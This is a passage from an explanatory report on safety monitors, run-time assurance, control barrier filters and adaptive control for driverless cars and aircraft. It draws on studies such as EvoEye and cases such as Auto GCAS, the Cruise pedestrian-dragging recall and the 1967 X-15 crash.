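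Researchers have developed partial solutions to the loss of coverage when conditions change. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, use unlabelled examples from the new conditions to derive a minimum coverage for shifts of limited size. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) also uses unlabelled data to deal with this loss. A developer could collect such examples during the first week of snow, but not for a hazard that nobody has encountered.

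Marques and colleagues tested their monitor on 15,321 frames from a driving simulator. They adjusted the threshold to each scene by giving more weight to similar calibration scenes. Calibration raised the share of flagged paths among those that would lead to a collision within 2.5 seconds from 4.6 to 89.6 per cent with one vision-language model and from 39.1 to 88.4 per cent with the other. However, the calibrated monitor also flagged 51.8 and 44.5 per cent of the safe paths, respectively.

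The test scenarios were new to the monitor, but every scenario in the study involved hard braking, pedestrians on the road, or walls. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that exchangeability may not hold even among these scenarios. Coverage close to the 90 per cent target is therefore encouraging for new versions of known dangers, but weak evidence about unknown ones.

### A hundred false alarms for one true alarm

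About one frame in six was dangerous in that test, and even the better-covered model produced three false alarms for each true one. Novel hazards are far rarer on real roads. If one scene in 100,000 contained a novel hazard, a monitor that detected 99 per cent of such hazards and had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about 100 false alarms for each true one.

| | Scenes | Expected alarms |
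|---|---|---|
| Novel hazard | 1 | 0.99 |
| No novel hazard | 99,999 | about 100 |

The probability that an alarm is genuine is

0.99 / (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1%

If each scene lasts ten seconds, a car that braked hard on every alarm would brake needlessly about once every three hours. A fleet of 3,000 such cars, each driving ten hours a day, would brake needlessly nearly 11,000 times a day. If one needless stop in 1,000 caused a rear-end collision, the fleet would have about 11 of these collisions a day. The same fleet would meet about 108 novel hazards a day. Hard braking might still be worthwhile if it prevented a serious crash in many of those encounters, but not if most of the hazards were harmless to drive past.

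Raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 per cent would hardly help, because it would add only 0.01 true alarms on average. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would leave ten false alarms for each true one. Engineers could also require two monitors to agree before raising an alarm. If the monitors' errors were independent, false alarms would fall from 100 to 0.1, while detection would fall only to 98 per cent. In practice, the errors may not be independent, because the same patch of fog could set off both monitors.

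### EvoEye: a monitor that learns from its mistakes

A monitor can avoid the question of what is unfamiliar by predicting collisions directly. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, presented one such monitor in July 2026. It takes signals from four parts of the driving software:

- the positions, headings and speeds of detected obstacles
- the paths that the software predicts for them
- the car's own planned path
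- the commands for steering, throttle and brakes

A small neural network combines these signals over the last ten frames and estimates the risk of a collision in the next three seconds. This takes about 6 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

The refinement loop starts with a monitor trained on simulated drives. A search program picks an earlier drive and either changes it slightly or samples a completely new one. It is more likely to make a slight change if the monitor made large or uneven errors on similar drives and the program has not yet tried many of them. The simulator runs the new drive, and the program compares the monitor's risk scores with what happened, counting both missed collisions and false alarms as errors. After every ten new drives, the monitor retrains on all the data. The experiment used five rounds, or 50 new drives.

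Cheng and colleagues tested EvoEye on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. The two scenarios were a highway where other cars cut in and a junction where no signal protected the car's path. They compared EvoEye with three existing monitors. Time to collision uses relative positions and speeds, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) applies fixed rules about safe distances, and SelfOracle uses the reconstruction error of camera images. The table shows recall, the share of dangerous frames that each monitor flagged, with thresholds set to flag about 5 or 1 per cent of safe frames.

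| Monitor | Highway, 5% | Highway, 1% | Junction, 5% | Junction, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 23.1% | 0.0% | 21.6% | 1.6% |
| RSS | 31.8% | 10.8% | 26.9% | 10.3% |
| SelfOracle | 30.6% | 8.3% | 52.5% | 23.5% |
| EvoEye before refinement | 47.0% | 17.6% | 76.3% | 54.3% |
| EvoEye after refinement | 53.9% | 22.0% | 77.6% | 55.8% |

EvoEye had most of its advantage before refinement. Refinement added at most 7 percentage points to overall recall, and retraining on randomly chosen drives achieved more than half of that gain on the highway. Refinement helped more in scenarios where the first monitor had missed the collision, raising recall at the 5 per cent setting from 25.3 to 39.8 per cent on the highway and from 35.0 to 47.4 per cent at the junction. On a score that combines recall with the share of alarms that were correct, a version that used only the predicted paths of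 obstacles did nearly as well as the full monitor at the 5 per cent setting and better at the 1 per cent setting, so adding the other three kinds of signal brought no clear gain on that score.

These false-positive rates are too high for a car that brakes on each alarm. At ten frames a second, a rate of 5 per cent means one false alarm every two seconds on average, though false alarms probably come in clusters. Requiring ten warnings in a row would remove many of them, but with that requirement the unrefined monitor warned of 34.7 per cent of highway collisions, down from 81.3 per cent.

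Cheng and colleagues did not test EvoEye on hazards outside its scenario space. They drew the training and test drives at random from the same two scenarios, and the search could vary only settings such as speeds, positions and the timing of a cut-in. The results therefore show that the monitor can learn unfamiliar combinations of familiar events, but they give no evidence about hazards such as a flood or a fallen power line. Any object that Apollo failed to detect would also be missing from the monitor's list of obstacles. The refinement happens before deployment, so the monitor does not change on the road.

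### Turning alarms into a level of risk

An alarm matters more when other protections are also weak. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) combines alarms with information about weather and faults to estimate the current collision rate. Engineers first draw a bow-tie diagram, with threats on the left, the loss of control in the middle and the consequences on the right. Barriers between them can stop an event from developing further.

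For a single threat with two barriers, the estimated rate is

collision rate = threat rate × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the barriers work in the present conditions. Suppose a car meets a slow vehicle once a minute. In clear weather, the driving network responds correctly 90 per cent of the time, and emergency braking prevents 80 per cent of the remaining collisions. The estimated rate is 1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 collisions a minute. If heavy rain and a blurred camera reduce the two probabilities to 60 and 50 per cent, the rate rises tenfold to 0.2.

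Hartsell and colleagues estimated such probabilities from simulated drives, and used an autoencoder to lower the first barrier's probability when images looked unfamiliar. In 608 further simulated drives, the estimates rose and fell with the number of collisions and fitted the results better than a single fixed rate, but they were too high in the most dangerous conditions. The risk calculation took only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors added about 0.2 seconds to each cycle. A car at 40 mph travels about 3.5 metres in that time.

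ReSonAte can respond to an odd image without identifying its cause, because the alarm the image triggers is enough to lower confidence in the driving network. But engineers have to list the classes of hazard in advance, and for the car in the experiment they listed only one, an obstruction on the road. If a sinkhole made the image look strange, it might raise the estimated risk of hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, but the calculation would not include the risk of falling in.

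### Understanding what is there

Vision-language models may help with the second step because they are trained on far more than driving data. A model trained on text about flooded roads and downed power lines might recognise one even if the car's own recordings never included any. Waymo uses a model trained with Google's Gemini to give its Driver "hints" in situations far outside its usual training data, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand after a collision. The model is too slow for real-time control and is poor at spatial reasoning, so faster components control the car while it runs.

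*Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that training driving models on language can reward them for plausible descriptions rather than ones that match what is in front of the car. It also notes that evaluations of driving models that use language do not test whether the models can detect unfamiliar inputs while driving, although methods for doing so exist.

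A model may describe a hazard accurately and still not change how it drives. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to add hazards such as fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 real driving scenes. It checked whether each model's written reasoning identified the hazard and whether its planned path responded to it.

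The best model, trained to keep its reasoning and actions consistent, reasoned appropriately in 18.2 per cent of cases and planned an appropriate path in 31.8 per cent. It did both, with the path following from the reasoning, in only 7.6 per cent, or five scenes. The other three models did so in about 4.5 per cent. One of them generated reasoning that called for slowing down for a cyclist, then a plan to speed up.

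If reasoning and path had been unrelated, the best model would have got both right in about 5.8 per cent of cases by chance, so recognising a hazard seems to have had little effect on the response. The sample is small, another AI model judged the answers, and none of the tested models had trained on generated images. Foutter and colleagues therefore treat the results as an indication of how the models cope with extreme novelty, not as a measure of driving ability.

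### How much do imperfect monitors matter?

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) estimates how failures at different steps contribute to accidents. In its model, a car moves at random between eight states, defined by whether it is fast or slow, whether it is at a junction or between junctions, and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking. The rates of movement between states come from recordings of human driving. When a hazard appears, perception may detect it at once, late or not at all. The driving policy, which in this model includes the safety monitors, may then fail to respond correctly.

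The researchers calculated the probability of an accident over 9,100 hours, a little more than a year of continuous driving. They first assumed a perfect response to every hazard detected on time, but assumed that perception initially missed one hazard in 1,000. The probability of a serious accident was 0.1 per cent. They then assumed perfect perception and a policy that failed at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour in hazardous states. The probability of a serious accident rose to 1.2 per cent, and the probability of any accident, including minor ones, exceeded 3 per cent. With a failure rate ten times lower, the probability of any accident was well below 1 per cent.

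Popov and colleagues conclude that safety depends heavily on the policy and its monitors. The comparison is uneven because one figure is a probability per hazard and the other is a rate over time. The perception experiment also assumed that the car would eventually detect every hazard and could not crash before detecting it. The model combines the policy and its monitors into one component, so it cannot show how much safety a better monitor would add.

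When the researchers combined the failures, making the policy much worse after a late detection hardly changed the result. The perception system missed at most one hazard in 10,000 in those experiments, so the two failures seldom coincided. A novel hazard could make them coincide far more often, since the car may both detect it late and have no suitable response. The model includes only one type of hazard, and braking is always the right response to it.

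## What protects people when the learned part is wrong?

A monitor's alarm helps only if the vehicle then does something safe. Engineers usually arrange this through run-time assurance, which lets a simple, trusted controller override a complicated, untrusted one.

### A simple controller behind a capable one

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic design. A primary controller, which may be a neural network or a person, drives or flies the vehicle. A monitor checks each action the controller proposes. If an action would be unsafe, a backup controller replaces or modifies it. Engineers keep the backup simple enough to verify thoroughly.

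In the version called Simplex, the system switches completely from one controller to the other. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule as

u_act = u_des if the predicted next state is in the safe set,

u_act = u_b otherwise.

Here u_des is the action the primary controller proposes, u_b is the backup's action, and u_act is the action that reaches the brakes or steering.

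Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule at that moment, from the smaller safe set, which contains only the states from which the controller can keep obeying the rules. A car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 mph is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything yet, but it is outside the safe set because it is certain to. The monitor has to switch before a car leaves the safe set.

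For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the boundary is the stopping distance. At speed v, with a delay τ before the brakes respond and a deceleration a, the car needs

vτ + v²/(2a)

At 20 m/s (about 45 mph), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres to stop. Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second and the obstacle is 45 metres away. The car can still stop, but if the learned planner holds its speed for another tenth of a second, the gap will be 43 metres, which is slightly too short. The monitor therefore has to brake now, while there is still enough room.

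This design suits learned controllers because nobody can test them enough to show that they are safe. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only if it happens no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. The monitor and backup are easier to verify because they only have to keep the vehicle out of danger, not drive it well. They also don't depend on how the primary controller works, so a developer can install a new release of the network without verifying the monitor and backup again.

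Hobbs and colleagues add that the backup is no substitute for some confidence in the primary controller. The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of the vehicle, so it becomes invalid if the real vehicle behaves very differently.

### How an F-16 avoids the ground

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning his F-16 at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. During the instructor's third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

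In this system, the untrusted primary controller is the pilot. According to the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the monitor predicts where the aircraft is going and looks up the height of the ground there in a stored database. The prediction has to include the recovery manoeuvre, or the warning would come too late. The recovery starts as soon as the predicted path touches the terrain profile, according to the Air Force Reserve Command. The backup controller is an autopilot that rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the terrain.

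Auto GCAS deliberately waits until the last moment to act. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) lists the system's three principles as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". The VAIL project ranks them in that order, with preventing collisions last. If the system cannot confirm which way up the aircraft is, it switches itself off, because a pull in the wrong direction could cause a crash. It must also not interfere with normal flying. LeClair and colleagues report that pilots of small aircraft often ignore or disable systems that give too many needless warnings.

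A strong recovery manoeuvre allows a later switch because it uses less height. After countering gravity, a 5 g pull has about 4 g left to bend the path upwards, while a 2 g pull has about 1 g. From the same dive at the same speed, the weaker pull would use roughly four times as much height. The Arizona aircraft was losing more than 900 feet a second, so an intervention two seconds sooner would have happened some 1,800 feet higher, where fighter pilots often dive on purpose.

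Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. The head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same figures as a minimum in December 2026, when she announced that Israel's F-16s would receive the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin's page still describes June 2019 as in the future, so its count may be years out of date. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. It also states that flying an intact aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these. The 98 per cent is a developer's estimate, but in a case such as the Arizona dive, the aircraft would almost certainly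 have hit the ground without the system.

The idea took decades to reach service. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, engineers had it working on an experimental F-16 in the 1980s, but data storage was not good enough for ordinary aircraft. The prospect of saving money eventually persuaded the Pentagon. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will now fit it too.

Small civilian aircraft are the next candidates. NASA's *Improved Ground Collision Avoidance System* puts deaths from this kind of crash at roughly 100 a year in the United States. Civilian autopilots generally pull less than 2 g, and light aircraft climb poorly but can turn tightly at low speed. The VAIL project's version therefore chooses between climbing straight ahead, to the left or to the right. LeClair and colleagues flew an experimental system 53 times. It avoided the terrain in re-creations of real accidents,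 and early results suggested that a choice of escape paths reduces the g-force needed. The flights also exposed critical flaws in the software.

Auto GCAS is strong evidence for run-time assurance, but its task is simpler than a car's. Mountains don't move, a database can store their heights, and the sky above a diving aircraft is usually empty. A car has to detect obstacles as it drives, and someone may be in the space it would move into to avoid them.

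### Changing an action as little as possible

Switching to full braking at the last moment would be unpleasant in traffic and dangerous for whoever is behind. A safety filter that uses a control barrier function is gentler because it adjusts the learned action only as much as safety requires.

Engineers first choose a function h(x) that measures the safety margin in state x. The safe set is every state where h(x) ≥ 0. If the vehicle moves according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action, then the filter permits only actions that satisfy

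∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α h(x)

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes. The number α, which is greater than zero, sets how fast the margin may shrink. If α is 0.5 per second, a margin of 40 metres may shrink by at most 20 metres a second, and a margin of 2 metres by at most 1. At zero it may not shrink at all, so a vehicle that starts in the safe set stays there. Among the permitted actions, the filter picks the one closest to the learned controller's choice:

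u* = the permitted u that minimises ‖u − u_learned‖²

*Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) states the condition and the filter in this form. For many vehicles, the second step is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve many times a second.

In the braking example, let D be the gap that will remain when the brakes respond, half a second from now. The margin is

h = D − v²/(2a)

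Braking at a rate b reduces the speed by b each second, so the margin changes at a rate of −v + vb/a. Putting this into the condition gives the least braking that the filter will accept:

b ≥ a(1 − αh/v)

Suppose the learned planner underestimates the danger and commands braking of only 1 m/s². With v at 20 m/s, a at 6 m/s² and α at 0.5 per second, the filter responds as follows.

| Gap now | Margin h | Least braking allowed | Planner's request | Braking applied |
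|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 m | 40 m | 0 | 1 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| 63 m | 20 m | 3 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| 43 m | 0 | 6 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 6 m/s² |

At 83 metres, the filter leaves the planner's choice unchanged. By 63 metres it has tripled the braking, and at 43 metres it commands maximum braking.

The h for a car approaching a wall is obvious, but *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that such functions are generally difficult to derive. Reachability analysis is one way to find the boundary. The computer starts with every state that counts as a collision, then works backwards to find every earlier state from which no available action could avoid one. The remaining states form the largest possible safe set. ACAS X also works backwards from a collision, but it weighs outcomes by their probability, while reachability analysis usually assumes the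 worst case. Reachability analysis is difficult with many variables because the number of states grows so quickly. With 100 values for each variable, two variables give 10,000 states and six give a trillion.

Developers can also train a network to represent the barrier function h. *Learning Performance-Oriented Control Barrier Functions Under Complex Safety Constraints and Limited Actuation* (2024) does this for systems whose brakes or motors have limited power. Engineers then have to verify the trained function, because it can be wrong just as the learned controller can.

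A correct filter can still produce bad driving. If a learned planner keeps directing the car straight through a parked van, the smallest safe change is to stop just behind the van, and the car may stay there. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, along with endless cycles and paths that never settle. Most filters for cars also cover only the next few seconds. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that they check for collisions and for leaving the road, but not for whether a manoeuvre leads towards a restricted area. A car could therefore pass every check while driving up a closed freeway ramp.

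### A dry-road filter in the rain

The filter in the table assumes that the car can brake at 6 m/s². On a wet road it might brake at only 3 m/s², and its stopping distance at 20 m/s would then rise from 43 to 77 metres.

If the car starts braking at 43 metres, as a Simplex monitor set for dry roads would make it do, it still has 33 metres left when the brakes respond. It reaches the obstacle at

√(20² − 2 × 3 × 33.3) ≈ 14 m/s

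or about 32 mph. The gradual filter does better because it begins to brake at 83 metres, but it asks for too little at first. By the time it demands more than 3 m/s², the car is doing about 17 m/s and has 41 metres left, when it needs 48. It hits the obstacle at roughly 6 m/s. The proof behind the filter contains no mistake; it was a proof about a car on a dry road.

Engineers could set the filter to assume braking of 3 m/s² everywhere. On dry roads the car would then leave an extra 33 metres clear ahead, other drivers would keep moving into the space, and the filter would brake each time. Hobbs and colleagues describe a more general remedy, a model that allows for a range of differences between prediction and reality. For example, a 5 per cent downhill slope reduces braking by about 0.5 m/s². A filter that always allows for such a slope would use 5.5 m/s² instead of 6 and start full braking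 at 46 metres.

An adaptive filter learns the size of these allowances from data. Suppose a fleet has recorded 1,000 emergency stops in rain, and the weakest averaged 3 m/s². The developer could set the limit at 3 m/s² in rain and keep it at 6 m/s² on dry roads. If the next stop is exchangeable with the recorded ones, as conformal prediction requires, the chance that it is weaker than all of them is 1 in 1,001. If 3,000 cars each made one emergency stop on a rainy day, about three of those stops would still fall short of the limit.

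The new assumption is that the road ahead resembles the roads in the recordings. Wet leaves, spilled oil or the first ice of winter would make this false, and the rain sensor would not detect them. The car's own recent braking also provides limited evidence. A gentle stop at 2 m/s² shows that the road offers at least 2 m/s² of grip, but the car can measure the actual limit only when its tyres begin to slide. If the car adjusts the limit while driving, the filter itself can learn the wrong limit.

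A filter that measures distance to solid objects does not respond to water, because the margin, h, contains no term for water depth. Better friction data would therefore not have helped in the San Antonio flood. People have to decide what the margin measures before the mathematics can be applied.

### The dispute over a separate check

Developers disagree about whether a driverless car needs an independent check. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* describes Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as building end-to-end systems, which go straight from sensor data to steering. Waymo also uses large networks, but it calls its separate validation layer "non-negotiable".

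Waymo's best argument for checking its learned models' output is that even the best models make confident mistakes, and a car cannot undo them. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, made this point to Axios. It is also hard to see how a pure end-to-end network reached its decision. Alongside the network's internal signals, Waymo's system produces an explicit description of objects, lanes and their properties, which another component can use to check a planned path. Waymo says this component tests every path against the limits of physics and traffic law and acts as a "hard backstop". Thirumalai says the company tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates, but Waymo has not published that comparison.

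The argument for a single network is that, when trained as a whole, it can learn to use details that an explicit description leaves out. A list of objects may record a pedestrian's position and speed but not that she is looking at her phone. Training the whole network together also improves every part towards the same goal. Separate rules can block the right action, such as crossing a solid line to get round a crash. Waymo accepts much of this argument. It replaced many specialised modules with a few large models, on the grounds that data is better than "brittle human priors" at determining what matters, and it trains its foundation model end to end.

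A single network can have other safeguards, including rewards for safe driving during training, large closed-loop tests and a human supervisor. The supervisor is the strongest of these when there is one. In a supervised Tesla, the driver backs up the computer, the reverse of the arrangement in Auto GCAS. A car without a driver loses that protection, and the training and tests take place before the trip begins. Waymo's argument is strongest for these driverless cars, because something still has to catch the errors that training and testing missed.

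But it is unclear how independent Waymo's layer is. The company describes it as "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. In the foundation model, the same decoder produces both the car's possible paths and the signals for validating them. Such a layer differs from the easily verified monitor that Hobbs and colleagues recommend. The layer may well include simple, fixed checks for physical limits, but Waymo has not explained which parts are learned.

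Shared errors could remove most of the layer's benefit. Suppose the Driver proposes a dangerous path once in 100,000 decisions and the layer misses one dangerous path in 100. If their errors are independent, a dangerous path gets through once in 10 million decisions. If the layer instead misses half of the dangerous paths because both systems misread the scene in the same way, one gets through every 200,000 decisions. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in 2025, even though the layer is supposed to check traffic law. Neither of the company's descriptions of the layer explains why it would have allowed that.

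Waymo also has a commercial interest in the answer. Axios notes that the industry-wide standards Waymo wants favour a company with its long head start. The disagreement would be easier to judge if developers published how often their safeguards intervene, how often those interventions are right, and what the safeguards miss.

### When the fallback causes the harm

On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a person struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) sets out what happened next:

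1. The Cruise car moved to the right and braked hard, but still hit her.
2. It came to an initial stop.
3. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a collision from the side.
4. Because of that, it chose to pull over out of traffic instead of staying where it was.
5. It moved off, "pulling the individual forward".

Krisher (2023), reporting for the Associated Press, put it more plainly: the car dragged her to the side of the street.

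Cruise had designed pulling over as a fallback to reduce risk. After a collision, the software chose whether to pull over or stay still based on what had been hit, where on the car, and how hard. In many cases it pulled over, which is sensible after a scraped door on a busy road. The choice depended on interpreting the collision correctly, and the software had the most trouble with a person lying on the ground in front of the car. In Simplex terms, the backup worked as intended, but in a state where it was not safe.

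Cruise spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to find out how often this could happen. On 26 October, two days after California suspended its permits, Cruise paused its driverless fleet and estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving four million miles a week would have one such collision every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

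The recall covered 950 vehicles. Cruise updated the collision detection software and said the new version would have kept the car still on 2 October. It installed the update on its supervised test cars and promised to do the same for the driverless fleet before returning it to service.

Staying still can also be dangerous, because a car that stops on a railway crossing, or in a fast lane after a light bump, can cause a second, worse crash. But blocking a city street for ten minutes delays other people, while driving off with someone under the car can kill them. A safer rule would let the car move only after confirming that nobody was beneath it or in front of it, but many cars were not designed to sense this.

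NHTSA had opened a wider investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five were collisions, three of which caused injuries, and in all five the car had tried to avoid the person. The agency closed the case in January 2025. By then Cruise had gone out of business, and its software was no longer in use on public roads.

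## Can a system safely go on learning while it operates?

Brakes wear, ice builds up on wings, and a gust can push a small drone off course in a moment. New software releases come too slowly to deal with such changes. Even Waymo's urgent school-bus fix began to reach cars about six weeks after the first known event. A system that measured the change and adjusted itself at once could be safer, if it adjusted correctly.

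Developers usually freeze safety-critical software between releases, because test results apply only to the version they tested. Larsen, Ali and colleagues write in *Robotic Safe Adaptation In Unprecedented Situations* that robot developers likewise write a new version and pay to certify it again when a robot's surroundings change unexpectedly. They also say that European machinery rules bar robots with any learned element in their control systems, which they consider too strict.

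Aircraft engineers have tried the alternative since the 1950s, and one of their early systems played a part in a fatal accident.

### How the X-15 adjusted its own controls

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew above 350,000 feet. The air there is so thin that moving the tail surfaces has almost no effect, while lower down the same movement turns the aircraft sharply. One of the three X-15s had an adaptive controller to deal with this. It compared the rate of rotation that the pilot requested with the actual rate, then moved the tail according to

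tail movement = gain × (requested rate − actual rate)

The gain sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error, and it needs to be higher in thin air than in dense air.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes a controller that set its gain without measuring the surrounding air. The controller raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, at the edge of instability, and then kept the oscillation below a preset size. As the aircraft descended into denser air, the oscillation grew and the controller lowered the gain. This is a very simple form of learning during operation, because the controller adjusted only one number for each of the three axes of rotation.

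The adaptive controller in the third X-15 worked well for most of its 65 flights. It damped the aircraft's swings earlier during re-entry than the fixed controllers in the other two X-15s, and only two lasting failures affected its performance. It also coped with changes to the aircraft. Engineers once coated one side of the tail with experimental material, making it an inch thicker than the other side, and the handling stayed the same.

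The controller was vulnerable because it adjusted its gain based on the size of an oscillation at one frequency. Thompson and Welsh explain in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements could add to the signal at that frequency, so the controller lowered the gain too far. A very large command overloaded the electronics and hid the small oscillation, so the controller raised the gain so far that the system became unstable. The gain was usually somewhat wrong, but pilots seldom noticed.

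### The accident of 15 November 1967

On its last flight, the aircraft carried an experiment in a wing pod that had previously flown only at lower altitudes. The experiment's motor was an ordinary commercial part that nobody had tested in thin air. According to Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the motor began to arc at about 90,000 feet, one minute after launch, and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes.

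The noise repeatedly drove the gains too low. Warning lights came on, and the pilot, Major Michael Adams, reported losing the dampers that steadied the aircraft in pitch and roll. The nose was drifting to the right. Ground controllers had seen erratic data but told him the flight looked good. One of the main instruments had two modes, and nothing showed which was on. Adams seems to have mistaken one for the other. He then switched to manual control of the thrusters and apparently forgot to turn off the adaptive controller.

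The aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet and close to Mach 5, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014). It spun three times and came out upside down in a steep dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive controller began swinging the tail surfaces between their limits as fast as they could move. These surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so the oscillation left no way to correct either. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation began, and Adams died.

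Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and that turning off the adaptive controller would probably have prevented it. But the electrical fault came first, and they think the flight could very likely have recovered if ground control had abandoned the mission at the first clear signs of trouble. The controller was therefore the last of several causes. Engineers already knew that it tended to oscillate near its maximum gain, but had considered this harmless. NASA (2015) concludes that a combination of faults can be fatal even when each is harmless by itself. It also quotes Jeb Orr's warning that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed this oscillation, which an older mathematical method helped to explain.

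According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), that accident was the only one until then to kill a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. This is weak evidence that such systems are safe, because few crewed vehicles have used them.

### Adaptive control after the X-15

In the 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 in which neural networks adjusted the controls after engineers simulated a jammed tail surface. NASA later tested adaptive controls on a full-scale F-18. According to NASA test pilot James Less, the F-18 work was meant to keep an aircraft flyable after structural damage or control surface failure.

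For its Space Launch System rocket, NASA chose a much more limited design. A fixed controller provides most of the control, and an adaptive part raises the controller's gain when the rocket strays too far from its path and lowers it when unwanted vibrations appear. The engineers kept the adaptive part simple enough to analyse with traditional measures of stability. In 2013 they installed the software in an F/A-18 and flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories. NASA states that this design avoids the X-15's shortcomings.

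### How fast should a system adapt?

Many adaptive systems update an estimate with a rule of this form:

new estimate = old estimate + η × (measurement − old estimate)

The learning rate η is a number between 0 and 1. At 1 the system adopts each new measurement completely, and at 0 it never learns.

Suppose a car estimates its brakes' effectiveness relative to new brakes, starting at 1.00. It divides each braking command by this estimate, so an estimate of 0.50 doubles the pressure. The table compares two events. In the first, a faulty sensor gives a single false reading of 0.50. In the second, the brakes overheat and their effectiveness really falls to 0.50.

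| Learning rate | Estimate after one false reading | Excess braking at the next stop | Stops needed to get within 0.05 of the truth after a real loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 67% | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 11% | 11 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 3% | 45 |
| 0.8, but changing by at most 0.05 per stop | 0.95 | 5% | 9 |

With the highest rate, one bad reading makes the car brake 67 per cent harder than intended, so it could be hit from behind. With the lowest rate, the car adapts far too slowly to a real loss. Its estimate is still 0.80 after ten stops, so it gets only 63 per cent of the braking it needs.

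The last row shows a bounded update, which limits how far the estimate can move at each step. In this example it does better than a rate of 0.2 on both measures, but it only delays the effect of a persistent fault. A sensor stuck at 0.50 would bring the estimate down to 0.55 in nine stops, just as a real loss would. The interference on the X-15 was also persistent.

### Neural-Fly

A system can adapt faster without becoming erratic if it has less to learn. In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) used this idea to fly a small four-rotor drone through a wind tunnel. The force of the air on a drone depends in complicated ways on its motion and the wind, but they found that the effects in different winds have a common structure.

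Before the flights, they trained a neural network on 12 minutes of data from six wind conditions. The network learned a set of force patterns that apply in any wind. In flight the network stays fixed, and the drone adjusts only how much of each pattern to include:

f̂ = φâ

Here f̂ is the estimated force, φ is the network's patterns, and â is the list of coefficients that the drone keeps updating. The drone updates them using both its distance from its intended path and the error in the predicted force. Adjusting the whole network would be too slow for a control loop that runs about 100 times a second, and could produce unpredictable commands.

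In winds of up to 12.1 m/s (27 mph), Neural-Fly kept the drone within centimetres of its path. Its average tracking error was 66 per cent lower than that of a conventional nonlinear controller, and 42 and 35 per cent lower than those of two leading adaptive controllers. The drone also flew through gates only slightly wider than itself in gentler or varying winds, and it flew outdoors using only its own sensors.

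O'Connell and colleagues tested the controller on real hardware and also proved that it remains stable even if the learned patterns are imperfect. The proof covers how closely the drone follows a chosen path, not whether that path is safe.

### Calling for an expert

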